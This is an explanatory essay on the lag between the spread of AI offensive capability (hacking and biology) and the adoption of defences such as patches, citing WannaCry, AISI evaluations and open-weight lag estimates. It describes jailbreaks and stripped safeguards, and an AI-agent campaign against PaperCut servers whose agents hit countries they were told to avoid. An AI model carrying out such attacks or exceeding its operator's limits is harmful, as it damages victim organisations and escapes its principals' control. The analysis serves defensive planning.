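# Adoption lag of defensive technologies and the spread of AI offensive capability

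## Why a defence that exists may not be in place in time

The adoption lag of a defensive technology, such as a vaccine or a software update, is the time between when it becomes available and when it is in place where people need it. Researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) compare this with the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given date) and its availability to almost anyone. They worry about offensive capabilities, meaning whatever an AI system enables an attacker to do, mainly in hacking and biological harm. If adoption takes longer than diffusion, attackers can get their tools before the likely victims get their protection, even if that protection was available from the start.

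### The WannaCry worm

The problem is older than capable AI. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released the security update *MS17-010* (2017) for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. A software flaw that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability, and a change to the software that removes it is called a patch. This vulnerability was serious because an attacker could run programs on an unpatched machine by sending it the right messages. Two days later, *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), from the US government's computer emergency team (US-CERT), urged users and administrators to install the patch.

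On 14 April a group known as the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, according to CERT-EU's *WannaCry Ransomware Campaign Exploiting SMB Vulnerability* (2017). EternalBlue was an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. WannaCry broke out on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. It encrypted a machine's files, demanded about $300 in bitcoin for the key, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other unpatched machines without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft, in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), traced the exploits behind the attack to a theft from the US National Security Agency.

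The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and ambulance services, although the attackers had not singled out the NHS. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that trusts cancelled about 19,500 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

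WannaCry could have done much more damage, but on the first evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the worm's code that stopped it locking machines. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared hospital records from the week of the attack with those from the surrounding months. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. Deaths in emergency departments did not rise, though Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm. The health department estimated a much higher cost of £19 million in lost output plus about £73 million for IT support and recovery.

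The trusts had not applied the patch against WannaCry, although NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to do so. NHS Digital could not compel them, and no national body had a formal way of checking whether they had complied. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch for them had been available for two months. A minority ran Windows XP. Trusts could not update some of that equipment themselves, including MRI scanners, because the vendors managed the software. Microsoft had also stopped issuing general updates for XP, and it made this one available to everybody only after the attack had begun (Microsoft, *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks*, 2017).

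Arguments about defence often conflate three questions: whether anyone can build the defence, whether the people who need it will deploy it, and whether they will do so before the attack arrives. In the case of WannaCry, Microsoft had a patch available by 14 March, and most machines eventually received it. Windows users who had automatic updates switched on had the patch in time, but deployment elsewhere was too slow. Showing that a defence works therefore does not establish that it will be in place when needed. How quickly it spreads depends a great deal on who has to act and whether anybody can make them.

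### Coverage, exposure and the late adopters

The share of systems or people that a defence protects at a given time is its coverage. Plotted against time, coverage tends to trace an S. Few adopt at first. Adoption then speeds up as the product gets easier to obtain and people see others using it, and it slows again when those who remain are the ones with the least money, skill or interest. The usual idealisation is the logistic curve,

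C(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where C is coverage, m is the day on which it reaches one half, and r sets the pace. Automatic updating can cut out much of the slow start. It does less for machines that are switched off or too old, or that belong to somebody who has disabled updates for fear of breaking something.

Suppose a patch's coverage follows a logistic curve, reaching 10% of machines on the day of release, 50% by day 30 and 90% by day 60. Coverage then reaches 99% at about day 93, so going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that everyone adopts eventually. The patch against WannaCry was about the most famous in the world, yet *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) relayed the journalist Zack Whittaker's report that as many as 1.7 million internet-connected devices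 were still open to the leaked exploits. Three years later, an analysis from SANS, a security training organisation, still put the number of vulnerable systems facing the internet in the thousands, even after a heavy allowance for false detections.

Late adopters are also often the most vulnerable organisations. NHS Digital's review of the attack, cited by the National Audit Office, found that trusts with relatively mature security mostly followed its advice, while the vulnerable ones took no action. Even when coverage is high, the organisations still unprotected can therefore be largely those that an attack would hurt most, and an attacker who can scan the whole internet can find them with little trouble.

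Exposure is the share of systems that are unprotected while a working attack exists, or that share added up over time. It depends as much on when the attack starts as on when defenders act. In the invented example, if the attack starts on day 59, about 11% of machines are still unpatched, and the average machine is exposed for a day and a half. If it starts on day 4, 87% are unpatched and the average exposure is 28 days, about eighteen times as long, even though patching is no slower.

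It is realistic to expect an attack within four days of a vulnerability becoming public. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 31 August 2026, when one operator directed a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server that schools and offices use around the world. The agents wrote exploits for two vulnerabilities that had become public four days earlier, and they broke into a first victim less than four hours after starting. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on an inexpensive open-weight model, which its developer cannot recall because anyone can download its parameters, run them and modify them. One campaign does not establish a trend, and Ezra and Zhang write for an investment firm, but the case shows that a small operator can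 now attack faster than many patching routines were designed to handle.

Security researchers measure how quickly attackers and defenders act. Time-to-exploit is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. For example, Ezra and Zhang report that in October 2026, attempts to exploit two flaws in the web language PHP reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix. Time-to-remediate is the time an organisation takes to fix a known vulnerability on its own systems.

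### The adaptation buffer

WannaCry's victims had a patch and a warning but didn't install the patch in time. With AI, the warning may come earlier and be vaguer. The policy researcher Helen Toner named this warning period the adaptation buffer in her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The essay argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models.

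Toner's objection rests on two cost trends. Training the best model of the day costs more and more, while matching any fixed level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Helping a novice hack a power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage takes a fixed level of performance, so a government that wanted to keep that capability out of reach for good would have to watch ever smaller actors, ever more intrusively, and with less and less success. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect.

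Toner therefore proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as a limited window in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do, and using it to put protections in place. Some of that work relies on defenders having a capability that attackers still lack, for instance by building the best models into security software before equivalents spread. Much of it needs no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders and helping the operators of critical infrastructure. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the window. Developers can delay the open release of equivalent models, and better forecasting can let preparation start earlier, once a capability is clearly on its way.

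Toner does not promise that the window will be long enough. New techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure security might prove very hard to overhaul. If AI advances fast enough to bring several new threats within a few years, she does not "particularly like our chances". She also confines the argument to people misusing AI, and is less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. The buffer gives defenders a rough deadline, but they may not be able to finish the work by then. Their position is in one respect harder than in 2017, because they may know that a capability will spread without yet having a finished patch.

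### Societal adaptation

A buffer of a year or so is useful only to the extent that a society can prepare during it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this work adaptation and define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They separate it from capability-modifying measures, which change which capabilities developers build or who gets them, and which they expect to weaken over time as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. People also strip safeguards out of open-weight models or trick models into ignoring them.

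The framework follows a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can act on the last three links. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, for example through a credible threat of punishment. Defence, such as patches and firewalls, makes the attempts that still occur less successful. Remedy limits the damage after the initial harm, as NHS staff did in May 2017 when they fell back on pen and paper and diverted ambulances. A society that recovers well can therefore tolerate some delay in its defences, at least against harms it can recover from.

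To adapt, a society has to repeatedly identify and assess risks, find and weigh possible responses, implement them, and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. They single out pace as one reason this is especially hard with AI, since AI may create problems faster than institutions can implement solutions, and some of the damage may be permanent.

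Historical precedents suggest that societies can adapt to serious dangers, but slowly. The companion essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the car as its main precedent. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for much of the twentieth century. From around 1970, seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving brought deaths down, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Societies also learned to reduce smoking, but only decades after its dangers were widely understood. In both cases people adapted while the harm was going on, and the harm helped create the demand for action. Learning this way is tolerable when each accident is small and separate, but it is a poor model for an engineered pandemic.

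Toner and Bernardi et al. thus identify the same constraint through different arguments. If a dangerous capability will eventually reach almost everyone, people can still influence only how much protection is in place by then and how long they have to deploy it.

How quickly defences are adopted affects how drastic plans for very powerful AI need to be. A pivotal act is a single decisive action, usually by one actor with advanced AI, meant to end the period of acute AI risk. A pivotal process pursues the same goal gradually, through the work of many actors. A pivotal process may be enough if hospitals, software companies and governments can put protection in place before dangerous capabilities reach almost everyone. Otherwise, the case for drastic measures is stronger, even if every defence is known to work.

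## How AI offensive capability spreads from leading laboratories to everyone

The diffusion lag has several stages. A new capability usually appears first in a model that a leading laboratory is still testing. The laboratory may share that model with a few organisations before opening it to the public, and even after that the model stays on the laboratory's servers, behind safeguards. Later, another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same capability. In the last stage, such a model runs on hardware that ordinary people own.

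### Following one capability through the stages

In 2026 the ability to attack a whole company network without human help passed through most of these stages. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs the simulation and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to selected partners on 7 April so they could secure their own software.

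By late July, four publicly released models had completed the simulation, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All four were closed-weight, meaning that their developers keep the parameters private. Kimi K3 came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the weights by 27 July. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so an open-weight model could sometimes succeed less than four months after Mythos Preview went to its first users. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten and completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3.

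Some makers of open-weight models have also tried restricted access. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai was offering its new GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights soon afterwards.

The developer of a public but closed model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which are designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, before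 releasing it. AISI's later tests, described below, suggest that the model still had considerable offensive ability.

Releasing a model's weights does not immediately let people run it on a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about three trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, such a model needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a gaming card holds. Most attackers would have to rent hardware or pay a hosting company, which leaves records. This is still a much lower barrier than training the model.

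### What moves a capability along

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown attribute the falling cost of matching a given performance to cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms. Toner also relies on this falling cost. It lets more actors afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. It also lets the leaders get more for their larger budgets and move on to capabilities that nobody had before, which the paper calls the performance effect.

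A little algebra shows how the effects combine. Say that a dollar buys E(t) units of useful training at time t. A capability that requires K units then costs K / E(t), and this cost falls as E rises. Meanwhile, a leader with budget B can buy B × E(t) units, which keeps growing. If the leader always spends R times as much as a follower, both budgets stay constant, and E grows by a factor g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

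ln R / ln g years.

With g = 3, a follower that spends a hundredth as much as the leader is a little over four years behind, and one that spends a tenth as much is about two years behind. To be only six months behind, a follower would have to spend more than half as much. The measured lags in hacking are around six months, so either the best open-weight developers have budgets much closer to the leaders' than people tend to assume, or they are getting help.

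Other developers catch up partly by reading published research and learning what worked elsewhere. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on standard tests and badly on advanced hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced offensive requests, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would have collected few examples of advanced hacking. Results from the joint government test fit this explanation. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits for 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest closed models reached it 20 times on average.

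If the hypothesis is right, safeguards slow the spread of a capability as well as its misuse. They did not slow every laboratory for long, though. About three weeks after that test, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench among the models it had tried. Axios reports that Chinese laboratories are fine-tuning their open-weight models specifically for cyber tasks, which can be done without distilling a safeguarded model.

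The access effect described by Pilz, Heim and Brown concerns who can train a model, but most attackers will never train one. They can wait until a single capable developer publishes its model's weights, and from then on only the price of running the model matters to them.

### How fast the frontier moves

AISI measures progress in hacking with a "cyber time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time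 horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which means growth by a factor of nearly 6 a year. The revised estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

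Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is hard to say by how much because the test was nearly too easy for them. It contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI does not know whether the two models began a faster trend or were a one-off jump. The token limit also makes the results understate what current models can do, but without it their success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

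Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known vulnerabilities. The evidence of a leap in finding new ones is weaker. The start-up AISLE, for instance, says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. The capabilities needed for different parts of an attack can therefore spread at different speeds, and some may already be widely available.

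### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI estimates the lag by counting the months between the release of a new open-weight model and that of a closed model that scored about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported the first public results in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

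The lower figure thus measures isolated skills, and the higher one the ability to complete a long attack, for which AISI has fewer tests. The estimate applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability.

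A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a half as long as the leading model can. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Both findings are compatible with AISI's.

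Kimi K3.1 Pro then closed much of the gap with the spring's leading models. Moonshot announced it in October 2026 and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. The two models performed about equally well, and neither could complete AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held while the level of openly available capability has risen. Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April, so anyone could download roughly the restricted capability about seven months later. This estimate of the lag is rough because it relies on three networks, but it is probably the most useful one for somebody planning a defence.

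*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI runs its own tasks on every model with the same token limits, whereas the Epoch index, at least in its June version, combines published scores from many sources with different set-ups and leans towards exploit development. The index also includes some of AISI's results, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

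The two methods also start from different models. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, and counting back six or seven months gives January or February 2026. On AISI's short tasks, the older GLM-5.2 also matched the closed frontier of February. Both methods place the summer's best open-weight models near the closed frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, so much of the disagreement may come from counting from different release dates.

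| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on a long attack |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Over 4 months to release, about 5 to open weights |

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI puts their average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. If safeguards hinder distillation, we would expect a longer lag in hacking, but the sudden jump at the frontier in April could also have caused it.

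### From a test network to a real one

"The Last Ones" is easier than most real targets. The model starts inside the network, a planted route leads to the goal, no defenders or security tools respond, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. A success shows that a model can take over a small, neglected network once somebody has given it a way in. That is worrying enough for small organisations, but it is little evidence that the model could do the same to a well-run bank.

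AISI's newer tests remove some of these advantages. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the network in every run they completed, through paths its designers had not intentionally created. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Ordinary customers would not get this performance, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but anyone who downloads an equally capable open-weight model will get it.

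The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". The difficulty labels are evidently imperfect, since Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but the results suggest that a model working alone still cannot succeed against very difficult targets.

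Open-weight models can also attack real software. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An attacker would still have to get those users to visit a malicious website, which is one reason Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, warns against treating an exploit as a finished attack.

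Prices have fallen fastest for the weaker models. AISI calculated that one long run on a simulated network, at the developers' advertised prices, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Short tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro.

An attacker cares about the cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. If a model costs $50 a run and succeeds one time in ten, compromising a network costs $500 on average, probably less than a skilled person would charge for 20 hours of work. This calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying. On a monitored network, nine failures may be enough to get the attacker caught, so cheap attempts favour attacking many poorly defended targets over a single well-defended one.

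### How quickly attackers take it up

Attackers have adoption lags too. They have to notice that a model is good enough, connect it to their tools and find a worthwhile use for the access they gain. The print-server campaign of 31 August 2026, which targeted PaperCut software, is the best-documented example of how far at least one attacker has progressed through these steps.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites the campaign in its introduction as evidence that AI is already speeding up both attack and defense in computer security. Its source is SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, which reports GreyNoise's findings, so all three accounts rest on the same detailed set of observations. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's server since early July, when it was being used against other kinds of internet-facing equipment, before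 the AI agents joined the operation.

Once the full campaign began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise counted 440 compromised installations in all. The agents collected login credentials from 280 of them but gained full administrative control of the network at only 12 organisations, which took between 5 and 144 minutes each.

The other cases can't all be counted as successful defences, because the attacker had not followed up on many of them by the time GreyNoise stopped observing. The early stages of the attack had moved so fast that they created a backlog at the later ones. A commercial web firewall did stop the attack on at least one target, and GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still helps. The attacker also lacked full control of the agents, which hit organisations in several countries that the attacker had told them to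 avoid.

The inexpensive model behind the campaign came from DeepSeek, and the attacker ran it inside OpenAI's Codex, a program for running agents. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second firm's investigation of AI-driven attacks on PaperCut, found no new exploit technique. AI mainly reduced the human work of developing exploits, sorting targets and retrying failures across hundreds of systems. If that is typical, the lag that matters for common attacks is how long a moderately capable model takes to become cheap and convenient, which has already happened.

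It is much less clear how many attackers are doing this. The security firm Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August, according to Axios. Cases like this show that adoption has begun, but not how common it is. Investigators may also miss attacks in which AI left no obvious trace.

Lambert, who studies open models, argued in the autumn that uptake was too slow or too limited to justify the more alarming predictions. He believed GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, yet more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also thought that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have accelerated existing trouble without causing a step change. "Black October", a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, followed weeks later. Lambert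 largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming.

His argument is a useful corrective to the assumption that harm follows as soon as a model becomes available. But it came too early to test what happens when Mythos-level capability becomes public, because GLM-5.3 was still below that level on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better candidate for that test, but its weights have been public only since November.

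### Biology still needs hands

An AI model can carry out an entire hack on a computer, but making a biological agent requires laboratory work. Two controlled studies from early 2026 show how much difference this makes.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers the desk-based part of the work. Novices answered difficult biology questions, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, they also did better than experts who used only the internet. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

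The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly gave 153 novices either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and had them work in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

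Together, the studies suggest that models spread biological knowledge much faster than laboratory skill. A novice with a correct answer still needs manual practice and the experience to notice when something has gone wrong. The trial also provided a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, equip and supply without attracting attention. Professional biologists also seem to use language models mainly for work outside the laboratory. Bogaart and colleagues list literature review, writing and coding among the common uses.

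These bottlenecks may not last. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those available in December 2026, and people have had more practice using AI since then. Better models could give more useful help when an experiment fails, and might make better use of photographs or video from the bench. The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn many beginners into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but it cannot show how long that will remain true. There is not yet an estimate for biology, comparable to the open-weight lag in hacking, that defenders could use to predict when this will change.

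## How long a software fix takes to reach the machines at risk

The best open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by about half a year, which gives defenders some time to prepare for a new general ability. They have much less time to respond to a single vulnerability, because attackers can start work on a flaw as soon as they learn it exists, while a fix has to pass through a chain of people before it protects anyone.

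### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Before a flaw can be fixed, someone has to find it, and AI has made finding flaws much faster. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, now finds several a week in programs where it once found a few a year, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026).

Whoever finds a flaw has to confirm that it is real and report it to the developer, who checks it again. For a free, open-source program, the developer may be a volunteer with a day job. AI tools produce reports with little effort, but checking each one still takes an expert's time. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog that has forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a data-transfer tool built into many products.

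Outside researchers who find a flaw usually keep it secret while the developer works on a patch, but they set a deadline so that the developer cannot delay indefinitely. From 2021 Project Zero gave developers 90 days to produce a patch, then waited another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes after 90 days even if no patch exists, and will shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

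Writing a patch means finding the underlying mistake, looking for the same mistake elsewhere and correcting it without breaking anything. Veracode's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Reveals About the State of Application Security* (2026) reports that organisations took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in each of the top three categories, based on data the security company contributed to Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Testing throughout software development found these flaws, and many were probably low priorities, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast a developer can work in an emergency.

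The developer then tests the patch and ships it, often on a fixed schedule. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month. Ullrich (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* that the July batch covered 622 vulnerabilities, plus 427 in the Chromium code that Microsoft's browser uses. A patch that is ready at a random moment waits about 15 days on average for a monthly release. If a customer also installs updates once a month, on an unrelated schedule, that adds another 15 days on average, so a month can pass before a finished patch is installed even if everyone keeps to schedule.

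Many products contain components from other companies, which further delays fixes. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the time between a supplier having a fix and the makers of the finished products shipping it. In 2022, for example, Project Zero reported five flaws in the software for Arm's Mali graphics chips. Arm had fixed them by August, but in November every Mali phone the team tested was still vulnerable.

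Finally, somebody has to install the patch. A home user may only need to restart a browser. A company has to know that it owns the software, check that the patch works with its other programs, get approval and find a time when it can restart the machines. Some of this caution is justified. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

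### The attacker's shorter path

An attacker who finds a flaw before the developer does can use it immediately. Security people call such a flaw a zero-day, because the developer has had zero days to fix it. Other attackers can wait for the patch. Because the patch changes the faulty part of the program, comparing the old and new versions shows roughly where the flaw was. These attackers still have to work out how to exploit it, but the exploit does not have to work on every machine, leave the victim's other software running or get anyone's approval. A failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm.

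This analysis used to take a skilled person days or weeks, which gave users time to install each patch while the flaw it fixed was still partly hidden. Lee's tests on Firefox fixes showed that language models are removing this delay. Project Zero now treats a delay of zero between patch and attack as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

The new disclosure deadlines follow from that assumption. If attackers can read a patch immediately, withholding the technical details for another month mostly deprives defenders of them. The argument is weaker for flaws with no patch, since publishing the details reveals to every attacker a flaw that only a few may have found. Project Zero answers that AI makes it more likely that someone else, possibly malicious, has already found the flaw. That is plausible for popular software that many people are searching with similar models,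 but less so for obscure products.

### How quickly organisations patch

Slow patching is much older than AI-written exploits. Eric Rescorla's *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003) followed web servers that ran a vulnerable version of the encryption library OpenSSL. Two weeks after the flaw and its fix became public, more than two thirds were still vulnerable. A worm that exploited the flaw then set off a second wave of patching. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), by Antonio Nappa and colleagues, covered 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular desktop programs, using records from 8.4 million computers. For the median vulnerability, half of the vulnerable computers had the patch after 45 days. When an exploit came out, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch.

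The best current figures come from Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarises the company's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). They cover software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as catalogued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In 2025 the median time to fix such a flaw completely was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

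Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026) gives more detail from the full report, which drew on more than 13,000 organisations. Between 60% and 70% of the vulnerabilities were still open after a week, whatever the year or the organisation's maturity. Organisations had not fixed 16% at all, up from 12%. They had presumably fixed the remaining 58% on some machines but not others.

The 43-day median measures how long an organisation takes to finish patching a flaw, and it presumably covers only flaws that were fully patched. The typical machine gets its patch sooner. The security company Qualys, which supplied more than a billion records for the study, counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. If 60–70% are open after one week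 and 35% after four, the half-life is roughly 15 days. That is shorter than the 45 days in Nappa's study, but the two are hard to compare because Qualys starts counting when CISA confirms that attacks have happened, and its customers are organisations that pay somebody to track their vulnerabilities.

Verizon suggests that the first-week rate may be an early measurement of a "speed of light", or upper limit, for ordinary patching, since three years of new tools and government pressure have barely changed it. But a steady rate is only weak evidence of a limit. Abbasi reports that a minority of organisations consistently beat the average by patching likely targets before CISA lists them. Any limit probably applies to manual patching, in which people sort the vulnerabilities, approve each change and wait for a maintenance slot. Qualys sells a more automated alternative, so it has a commercial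 interest in saying that manual patching can't get any faster.

Patching can also get slower overall when nobody is working more slowly. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) relays Verizon's explanation that there were more vulnerabilities to fix. The median organisation had 16 from the CISA catalogue to deal with in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024. An organisation that could fix 12 a year would keep up in 2024 but have four left over at the end of 2025, which would delay later fixes. The Qualys records fit this account. The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it stayed at nine days, while the number of cases grew from 296 million to 527 million in a year.

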